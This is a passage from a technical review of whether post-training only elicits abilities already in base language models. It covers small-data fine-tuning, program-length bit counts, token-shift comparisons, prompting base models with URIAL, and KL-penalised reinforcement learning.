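| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek r1-distill | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Without budget forcing, 1,000 examples gave more than four fifths of DeepSeek's improvement on MATH500 but only about half on AIME. The comparison is rough, because the two models learned from different teachers and AIME 2024 has just 30 problems. But it fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a small dataset brings a large early gain and more data still helps on hard tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues, though, found that training on their full pool of 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000, while a random 1,000 from the pool did much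 worse on AIME.

An automatic grader found only 53.6% of the solutions in *s1*'s training set correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. Training on this set still nearly doubled the model's AIME score. The model probably learned to work at length and check its steps, using mathematics it already knew, rather than learning much mathematics from the examples.

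The same recipe works much less well with weaker models. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) tested LIMO's data on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and reports AIME 2024 scores as low as 2.5%. This is consistent with the LIMO hypothesis, since a smaller model may lack the necessary knowledge.

### Elicitation that is not superficial

Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training for open models, called the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong in a 2025 Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He agrees that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour already present in the base model, which he calls elicitation, but he objects to the word "superficial" and to the lesson that a little data is enough. He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat tests, but that those gains often fail to carry over to harder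 tasks. With other data and methods, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a base model can learn to write out long chains of reasoning and improve on a range of tests.

Lambert cites OLMoE Instruct, an open model, as an example of how much elicitation can add. His team raised its average score from 35 to 48 without changing most of pretraining. But he counts midtraining as post-training, so some of those 13 points may come from a stage that Zhou and colleagues would have called pretraining.

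Lambert admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and says it is often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. That assumption makes the elicitation view hard to refute. If a small dataset works, the ability must have been there already, and if it fails, as LIMO's did on weaker models, the knowledge must have been missing. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the model's knowledge before fine-tuning it.

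Muennighoff and colleagues ran a partial check of this kind for reasoning. They had the original Qwen model attempt each problem up to 64 times and took its most common answer. These answers were still less accurate than s1's. But a majority vote discards a correct answer that appears in only a few attempts, so the original model may have been able to solve more of the problems than it got credit for.

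## Counting the bits that adaptation needs

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis had pointed to small datasets, small weight changes and well-chosen prompts, but had no common scale for comparing them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the length of a computer program as that scale. They restated the hypothesis as the claim that access to a pretrained model greatly shortens the program needed to do well on many difficult tasks.

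### A task and its shortest program

They define a task T by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule that scores each output. In grade-school mathematics, inputs and outputs are both text. One input might be "How many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the rule gives 1 for "five" and 0 for a wrong answer. A program's score on the task is its average score over problems drawn from the distribution, which in this example is its accuracy.

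The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score of P ≥ δ }

So C(T_90%) is the number of bits in the shortest program that solves 90% of such problems without outside help. The program would have to contain all the necessary information about English, everyday objects and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) is defined the same way, except that the program can also read a model's weights θ, which don't count toward its length. C(T_δ) minus C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task at score δ.

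Two inequalities follow:

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + a constant

K(θ) is the length of the shortest program that prints the weights. The left inequality holds because a program with access to the model doesn't have to use it, and the right one holds because a program without access can include a copy of the model.

The restated hypothesis is that many tasks of practical interest have a high C(T_δ) but a C(T_δ | θ) below some small budget b. This version no longer depends on the distinction between format and capability, which Zhou and colleagues had left undefined. Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw no principled way to choose b and δ, so they plotted the best score they could get at each program length.

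### Three ways to write a short program

To estimate the shortest length, the researchers built many programs of three kinds and measured their lengths. Each program is a Python script plus a file of compressed data.

A data program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and then uses the result to answer the test questions. The researchers compressed the examples with arithmetic coding, which uses about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. A token with a probability of 1 in 2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. The program has the same model, so it can reverse the coding. It unpacks a batch, trains on it, and uses the updated model to unpack the next batch.

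An adapter program stores a finished weight change, usually a low-rank update, at 16 bits per trained number. A variant, Bayesian-LoRA, also learns how many numbers each layer needs and how precisely to store them. As a baseline, the researchers stored all the weights of a fully fine-tuned model.

A prompt program decompresses a stored prompt and puts it before every test question, without changing the weights. The prompt contains a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task.

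The three models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3. The mathematics test was GSM8K, with training examples drawn from an expanded set of 395,000. For English-to-French translation, the researchers used 100,000 training pairs and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The third test, IFEval, checks whether a response obeys rules such as using only lowercase letters or no commas. IFEval has no training set, so the researchers collected 37,000 correct responses from a post-trained Olmo 3 model.

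### How short the programs were

Without adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. For translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight model from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU.

Most of those bits are probably Python code. The shortest programs were mostly prompt programs, whose script alone takes 3,704 bits. That would leave 654 bits (about 82 bytes) for the compressed mathematics prompt and 288 bits for the translation prompt. Prompts that short cannot contain much arithmetic or French.

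IFEval needed longer programs, and all three models reached their best score with slightly more than 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. Across the tasks, prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, small training sets at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest.

Further gains required much longer programs. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a single ImageNet image. That program was about 275 times as long as the 4,358-bit one and scored 6.2 percentage points higher. Even the largest programs did not improve on it substantially. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore accept Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that scores keep rising with more data, but do not count it against the hypothesis, because their version allows a task to need a short program for one score and a much longer one for a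 higher score.

### Reachable, and cheap to reach

The researchers also applied their methods to versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B with random, pretrained and post-trained weights. The table gives the best score from each starting point. A dash marks a value that the paper shows only in a graph.

| Model and task | Random weights | Pretrained | Program length for the best pretrained score | Post-trained |
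|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 1.1% | 67.6% | 5 × 10⁶ bits | – |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 26.6% | 68.5% | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits | – |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | – | 58.4% | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits | 82.8% |
| SmolLM3, IFEval | – | 49.6% | – | 70.5% |

With programs of 100,000 bits, the pretrained models were still far below their best scores. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1,250 bytes) brought almost no further gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance reachable and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. Olmo 3 7B needed about 500 times as many bits to do its best on GSM8K before post-training as after, and 2,500 times as many on IFEval.

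"Reachable" has a limited meaning here because, by the right-hand inequality, a program can match any existing model's score, even from random weights, if it includes a copy of that model. For Olmo 3 7B, that would take about 10¹¹ bits. The 1.1% in the table is the best result from programs built with the task's own training data, so pretraining supplied something that those data could not.

SmolLM3's figure of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, about 6.2 gigabytes, should also be treated with caution. It is almost exactly the size of the model's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program apparently stores a complete fine-tuned model and makes no use of the pretrained one. A program could instead contain the training set and repeat the fine-tuning, which should produce the same model. The researchers estimate that the training set takes about 3 × 10⁷ bits. By that estimate, post-training shortened SmolLM3's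 program by a factor of about 3,000, rather than the 5 million implied by the table.

Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K by 24 percentage points. None of the programs tried on the pretrained model came close to the new score, so post-training seems to have done more than reduce the number of bits needed to reach the old best score. Either it added something the pretrained model lacked, or the search missed better programs.

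The test data make this hard to settle. SmolLM3's post-training data included synthetic questions derived from the GSM8K training set, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. Conditional complexity ignores the size of θ, so moving examples from the program into the weights shortens the program. They acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect. To separate out that part, they repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a sentence-inference dataset, but they plot the results without discussing them.

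The comparison also includes midtraining, because the pretrained checkpoints come from the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3 then went through 3.2 trillion tokens of midtraining, about 85 times the 37.5 billion unique tokens in its post-training data. Olmo 3 7B had 150 billion tokens of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training. Some of the shortening, and some of the rise in SmolLM3's scores, may therefore come from midtraining. Running the same programs on a checkpoint from just before post-training would show how much.

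### What the output layer can recover

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, by Chen, Perin and colleagues, takes a different approach and defines superficial knowledge by where in the network it can be stored. A language model's last layer multiplies an internal state h by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze the rest of a base model and trained only a change to this matrix:

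scores = (W + ΔW)h

They adjusted ΔW to minimise the KL divergence from the aligned model's next-token probabilities to those of the altered base model. Whatever ΔW can recover counts as superficial, because the layers that relate the tokens to one another do not change. The table shows their results for Llama 2, with Meta's chat versions as the aligned models.

| Test | Model size | Base | Base with new output layer | Chat model |
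|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 7 billion | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 13 billion | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 7 billion | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 13 billion | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| AdvBench, harmful responses | 7 billion | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvBench, harmful responses | 13 billion | 80% | 0% | 0% |

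The new output layer removed all the harmful responses but recovered only about 58% of the average gain in mathematics. The predictions of the base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, where the new layer removed nearly all of the difference.

One of their examples is a problem about a customer who buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it multiplied each price correctly but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model gave the right total, $694. The researchers attribute the remaining error to a lack of deeper knowledge, though one wrong digit is weak evidence for that. The example also shows how broad their definition of style is, since it includes a new way of opening the response that led the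 model to work in steps and use the right method.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can read out. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B for GSM8K, the resulting programs were long and scored far below the best programs of similar length. Sending an output layer takes about 2.1 billion bits even for the smaller Llama 2 model, whose output layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights at 16 bits each. The objection doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' result, because they asked which part of the network has to change, not how many bits the change takes.

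The two criteria can give different results for the same change. *Represented but misread* compared six base models with their post-trained versions at judging whether statements, including negated ones, were true. In every model, a linear classifier on the internal states could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly, yet several base models answered badly. Post-training corrected their answers, mainly by changing weights in the middle layers. The base models already contained the information, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the change was not confined to the output layer.

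Post-training does not always make such information easier to use. In the same study, the models' internal states also separated human-written German texts from AI-written ones, but post-training made the models' answers about authorship worse on average.

### How firm the counts are

All these program lengths are upper limits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to lower them by storing a few training examples together with a few trained numbers that controlled how strongly each batch affected each layer. This did not improve on their earlier programs, and they could not tell whether those programs were already close to the shortest possible or the new method was poor.

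Because there are no lower limits, finding a short program supports the hypothesis, but failing to find one does not count against it. The hypothesis also requires the tasks to be complex without a model, and the researchers have no measurement of C(T_δ). They assume it is high, which is plausible for tasks that require natural language.

Other experiments suggest that some of the limits are much too high. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, or 208 bits, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their method uses a short list of numbers, which many layers can share, to recombine the strongest directions of each pretrained matrix. The model solved 91% of GSM8K problems after reinforcement learning, but only 83% after supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers.

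The size of the gain is uncertain because Morris and colleagues give the starting accuracy as 76% in their text but as 88.2% in a table, which takes the figure from another paper. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is more informative. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights.

That model had already been through post-training, so its 208 bits are not an estimate for a base model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) started from pretrained models. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap to full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 10,000 weights take 160,000 bits, compared with the 5 million that Olmo 3 7B needed for its best GSM8K score. Adapters were the longest programs in Vergara-Browne and colleagues'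 experiments, but they clearly do not have to be, even though the tasks and models differ.

The researchers' choice of what to count matters most for the shortest programs. They don't count the Python interpreter or any of its libraries, including the ones that run language models and do the compression. In theory, the choice of programming language changes every length by at most a fixed constant. But a constant of a few thousand bits makes little difference to a program of 10 million bits and could double one of 4,358. Someone could also put a whole program into a library and import it using very few bits. The researchers note this loophole and say they did not use it. They use the same libraries for every checkpoint, so the comparison between pretrained and post-trained models is more reliable than any single small figure.

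### From a short program to actual post-training

The 4,358-bit result is good evidence that Olmo 3 32B had most of its grade-school mathematics ability before post-training. If the program is a prompt, as its length suggests, it changes no weights and is too short to teach the model how to solve the problems, so it must have selected an ability already in the pretrained weights.

The same inference is weaker for a program that trains the model, because program length does not include computing time. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from random weights by playing against itself, and eventually beat the strongest chess programs. The rules of chess and a training procedure fit into a short program, but the starting network could not play and the program contained no games, so the skill came from the computation. A short program that trains a language model on problems with checkable answers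 might likewise create an ability that was not in the pretrained weights.

The program length also leaves out the search that produced the program. In Morris and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times, making 90,000 graded attempts. Each grade carries at most one bit, so up to 90,000 bits of feedback went into finding the 208 bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs so few trained numbers because the grades pick out what matters for the task, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the model also has to learn irrelevant details of the example solutions.

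A short program for GSM8K covers only one task, while post-training has to prepare a model for conversation, refusals, programming and many other uses at once. The program lengths for all these uses might add up to a large total. A short program also doesn't show that the developers' own training made a similarly small change to the model. A low-rank update can match full fine-tuning on a task even though full fine-tuning makes a high-rank change. Likewise, an 82-byte prompt can match a result that post-training reached by other means.

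To measure what a training run actually adds, one has to follow the run itself. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this purpose:

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓᵢ − L_test]

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the label of example i just before the model first trains on it, and L_test is the average number of bits per label on new examples after training. The difference counts only the learned information that helps on new examples.

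Suppose a model trains on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If coin tosses determined the labels, each takes one bit to encode during training and a new one still takes one bit afterwards, so the excess is zero, although the labels take 1,000 bits in total. If the labels follow a rule that the model learns after 20 examples, those 20 take about one bit each and the rest almost none, so the excess is about 20 bits. A data program in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments includes both the excess bits and the others, because it has to store the names and prices in its mathematics problems even if they teach the model nothing.

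In *Bits That Count* (2026), Donoway and colleagues argue that neither accuracy nor ordinary description length cleanly separates bringing out a latent ability from teaching a new one, because both processes can start from the same score and improve with more data. They use excess description length instead, on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. They report that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments link the difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand, so the bit counts are not the only evidence for the distinction.

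Excess description length depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so it is a property of a particular training run rather than of the task alone. Its definition also assumes a fixed set of labelled examples, so it does not apply to reinforcement learning without modification.

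## How far the outputs of aligned models differ from those of base models

Researchers can also compare a base model with the finished assistant by checking at each token whether the base model would have written the same thing. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced a simple test of this kind in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, seeking more direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis than LIMA's small number of training examples.

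### The token-shift test

The test compares a base model with its aligned version in three steps:

1. The aligned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the question and the answer so far, and gives a probability to every possible next token.
3. The researchers look up where the aligned model's token ranks in the base model's list.

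If the token ranks first, the position is unshifted. If it ranks second or third, the position is marginal, because the base model would still be fairly likely to choose that token. If it ranks lower, the position is shifted.

Lin and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 questions, using three pairs of models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama 2 and its chat version, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and Mistral and its instruct version. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. Lin and colleagues reported a slightly lower shifted share, 5–7% for the three pairs.

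Most shifted tokens set the tone or structure of the answer. Examples are "Thank", "However", "Here" (as in "Here are some") and the start of "Remember", and words that open a refusal or warning, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Most words that carried facts did not shift. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included the name "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's weight and length.

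The difference between the two models also shrank as the answer went on. After about five tokens, the aligned model's chosen token ranked above fifth on average in the base model's list, and near the end the base model gave it a probability close to 1. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports the same decline. The shifts in refusals also occur mainly in the first few tokens.

Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the facts come from the base model. The results support this, but they do not show what the base model would write on its own. When it predicts the name of the breed, its input already includes the aligned model's opening, which helps it a lot.

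### Why a few changed tokens can change the answer

Suppose the base model has a 77.7% chance of agreeing with the aligned model at each position, independent of the other positions. If the base model writes its own answer, always choosing its top token, it first departs from the aligned answer at the fourth or fifth token on average (1/0.223 ≈ 4.5), and from then on the two models are continuing different texts. The chance that its first ten tokens all match is only 8%. Real answers should diverge even sooner, because shifts are more common at the start.

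The probability of the whole answer also shrinks quickly. Take an answer of 200 tokens, of which 155 are unshifted, 29 marginal and 16 shifted, and suppose the base model gives these tokens probabilities of 90%, 20% and 2%. Its probability of writing exactly this answer is

0.9¹⁵⁵ × 0.2²⁹ × 0.02¹⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵

This number exaggerates the difference in behaviour, since very many other wordings would do just as well. How far a base model is from doing a task depends on the total probability it assigns to all acceptable answers, which the token-shift test does not measure.

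A change that affects only a few tokens can still be complicated. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. Working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Training changed few of the tokens, but those changes accounted for the gain in accuracy. When the base model wrote most of a solution and the trained model supplied a small fraction of the tokens, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level as that fraction increased. In the reverse experiment, a similarly small number of base-model tokens lowered the trained model's accuracy to the base level.

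*Nudging* (2024) reports that base and aligned versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo differed most often where the base model was uncertain. Its method therefore inserts the aligned model's tokens at those points and uses the base model's tokens elsewhere.

### Newer models and other training methods

The Qwen team measured shifts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. It ranges from zero, when the distributions are identical, to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. On solutions to the 2024 AIME problems, more than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero after training with DAPO. The share was over 98% for SimpleRL, which restricts the updates more tightly. DAPO has no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, so the penalty cannot be the only reason so few positions shifted. But DAPO did overturn some tokens that the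 base model had been confident about.

Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which repeated Lin and colleagues' test on models trained to reason, also found broader shifts after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%. It probably causes broader shifts because it trains the model to imitate text from another source, while reinforcement learning trains the model on text it has written itself.

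Most reinforcement learning in the Qwen study moved probability among tokens that the base model already ranked highly, but this depends on the method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a variant that made tokens with a base probability below one in a thousand the top choice over ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. This alone does not settle the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability.

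### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

If alignment mostly changes style, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, which goes before every question and leaves the weights unchanged. The 1,011-token prompt contains general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three example questions with answers. The answers address the question, list numbered points where appropriate and end with a short summary. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant refuses but offers sympathy and advice.

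The researchers tested URIAL on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 graded the responses to 800 ordinary ones for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the responses to 200 harmful ones for safety. The table gives the average score across these six aspects, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Developer's aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
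| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

GPT-4 scored about 4.8. With the two stronger base models, URIAL did better than the developers' own training. However, several of the grades are higher for answers presented in the style of URIAL's examples. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tasks such as programming and mathematics may still need fine-tuning.

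In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, an established test in which each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10.

| Base model | URIAL, first answer | Aligned version, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Aligned version, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
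| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored the aligned version on first answers only for the two base models in the table that Lin and colleagues had also tested. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the aligned version's first-answer score rose by 1.59 points and the URIAL score by only 0.10. Either the newer model's post-training added more, or URIAL brought out less of what the newer base model could do.

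The low follow-up scores are partly due to the format of URIAL's examples, which have only one question each. When Zhao and colleagues added a second question to each example, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the aligned version's 7.73.

Some of URIAL's success came from Lin and colleagues always taking the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings, a later Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Adding good examples raised scores further, but they levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

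Zhao and colleagues also used the same examples for prompting and for fine-tuning. On first answers, the two methods scored about equally for Mistral with up to 50 examples, and prompting scored higher for Llama 3.1 8B with 3 to 30. But fine-tuning on single-question examples also improved follow-up answers, while adding more of these examples to the prompt made follow-up answers worse. So even with little data, fine-tuning can generalize to new situations in a way that prompting with the same examples does not.

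### Learning to follow instructions without seeing any

Hewitt and colleagues looked for the least training that would make a model follow instructions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's responses without the prompts. An automatic judge preferred this model's responses to those of a model trained on both prompts and responses 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. It preferred the base model's responses 2.4% of the time in the same comparison.

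The base model had apparently learned to match answers to questions in pretraining. It gave the correct response a higher probability than a response to some other question in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than the fine-tuned model (77.4%). However, it gave other kinds of continuation a higher probability than either response. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that prompts containing example answers without their questions worked almost as well as prompts with complete examples.

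Training on a single narrow task also helped. After training on 571 poems, the model won 22.9% of comparisons and answered ordinary questions in prose. Training on chess games did not help.

Hewitt and colleagues then skipped training and multiplied the base model's probability for each token by a score from three handwritten rules. The rules make the end of the response more likely as it gets longer, penalise repeated tokens, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. None of them depends on the content of the question, yet the resulting model won 24.4% of comparisons against one trained on a thousand examples. This is good evidence that a very simple change can produce basic instruction following, but weaker evidence that it can produce a good assistant, since the rule-based model still lost about three quarters of the time.

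### Less variety between answers

The token-shift test uses only ranks, so it misses large changes in the top token's probability. If the base model gives its top token a probability of 30% and the aligned model gives the same token 99%, the test counts the position as unshifted. But anyone who samples several answers from each model will notice the difference.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with a "branching factor":

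B = exp(H/N)

The number of plausible next tokens at each step is roughly B = e^(H/N), where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over responses (the average of −ln p) and N is the number of tokens. Alignment generally reduced B by a factor of 2 to 5 in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. Over five tokens, a drop from 12 to 1.2 reduces the number of plausible openings from about 249,000 to 2.5. Further checks on OLMo 2 and Qwen models gave similar results.

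When Yang and colleagues gave a base model a short opening in the style of an aligned model, the base model's branching factor also fell quickly. They suggest that alignment steers the model toward text with few likely continuations, which the base model could already produce, rather than creating this behavior.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* examines whether alignment removes useful content along with variety. For a set of open-ended questions, the overlap in vocabulary between two answers from the same model was 0.11 for the Llama 2 7B base model and 0.34 for the chat version. But the chat model's answers averaged 552 words, compared with 149 for the base model. They often combined points that the base model spread across several samples, and they more often gave both sides of controversial questions. Content that appeared only in the base model's answers tended to be unhelpful.

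The same paper tried to reproduce the chat model's answers by prompting the base model. The best prompt included the chat model's answers to similar questions and a summary of its answer to the current question. The closest of five base-model samples then had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer, nearly equal to the 0.34 between two chat answers. However, the first figure uses the best of five samples while the second is an average over pairs, and the summary tells the base model what to write about. The result shows that the base model can express such an answer, but is weak evidence that the model would have chosen the same content on its own.

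### A formula for selection

For one kind of training, the effect of selection has an exact formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π0:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β D(π‖π0)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete response written by the model π, r is its reward, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give all the probability to the response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that with the penalty, the ideal trained model is

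π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into J, which gives

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β D(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same argument. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence that updates it.

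Suppose correct answers have a reward of 1 and all others 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,026. If correct answers had a total probability p, it becomes

p e¹⁰ / (p e¹⁰ + 1 − p)

| Probability before training | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.2% | 99.8% |
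| 10⁻⁹ | 0.002% | 33% |

The penalty for making such an answer nearly certain is about β ln(1/p), where p is its starting probability. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 for an answer that starts at 1%, which is less than the reward of 1. For an answer that starts at 10⁻⁹, the penalty is 2.07, which exceeds the reward, so the answer stays rare in the ideal model.

The formula never raises a probability of zero, and it keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses with the same reward. A reward for correctness alone would therefore preserve the variety among correct answers: if one was nine times as probable as another, it would stay nine times as probable.

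The formula also suggests why a few tokens can be enough. At each step, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for a token by the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference model might continue from it, then rescales. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. One opening has a probability of 10% and leads to a correct answer half the time, while the other has a probability of 90% and leads to a correct answer only 1% of the time. With β = 0.1, the first opening's probability rises to about 85%. Where the choice of token has no effect on the reward, the probabilities stay the same.

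### Where practice departs from the formula

The reference model has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the formula describes selection from that model's responses, not directly from the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning makes the example responses more probable, however improbable they were before.

The formula also describes an ideal result. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may have no setting of its weights that produces exactly π*, and that their account does not explain why, in real training runs, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), training approaches the Bayesian result as it converges, but in practice an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the divergence reaches a set limit.

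Most training runs stop well before the ideal, and they can only reward responses that the model writes. Morris and colleagues' GSM8K experiment used 90,000 attempts, and a response with a probability of 10⁻⁹ has less than a 0.01% chance of appearing even once in that many. The reward does not act directly on a response that never appears, but training on other responses can still raise that response's probability by changing the weights it depends on.

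When the KL penalty is weak, the formula limits change much less than it seems to. With β = 0.01, the ideal model would give the 10⁻⁹ answer almost all the probability, and methods such as DAPO have no KL penalty. In those cases, the main limits on the change are which responses turn up in training and how long training lasts.

Repeated rounds have a similar effect. If each round takes the previous round's model as its new reference, the exponents add up, and after n ideal rounds

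πₙ(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp(n r(x,y)/β)

Two rounds at β = 0.1 thus give the same result as one at β = 0.05, and raise the probability of the 10⁻⁹ answer to 33%. A third round raises it to 99.99%. Each round only reweights what the previous model could already write, yet the final model almost always gives an answer that the first model would give about once in a billion samples.

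## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: selection or new ability

In 2025 researchers began comparing models before and after reinforcement learning by giving both hundreds of attempts at each problem. If the base model also solves a problem in that many attempts, training may only have made correct solutions more common, which is selection. If only the trained model solves it, that model has a new ability, at least for that number of attempts.

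### How the training works

A widely used algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from DeepSeek. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, for instance eight.
2. A checking program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group to get an advantage, A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
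4. The update makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of the others less probable. Most versions also limit how far one update can shift a token's probability.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that group. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of eight will contain a correct attempt.

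### Counting success over many attempts

The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If p = 0.01%, that chance is only about 2.5%.

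Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n samples, with n at least k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is the chance that a random choice of k of those samples includes a correct one:

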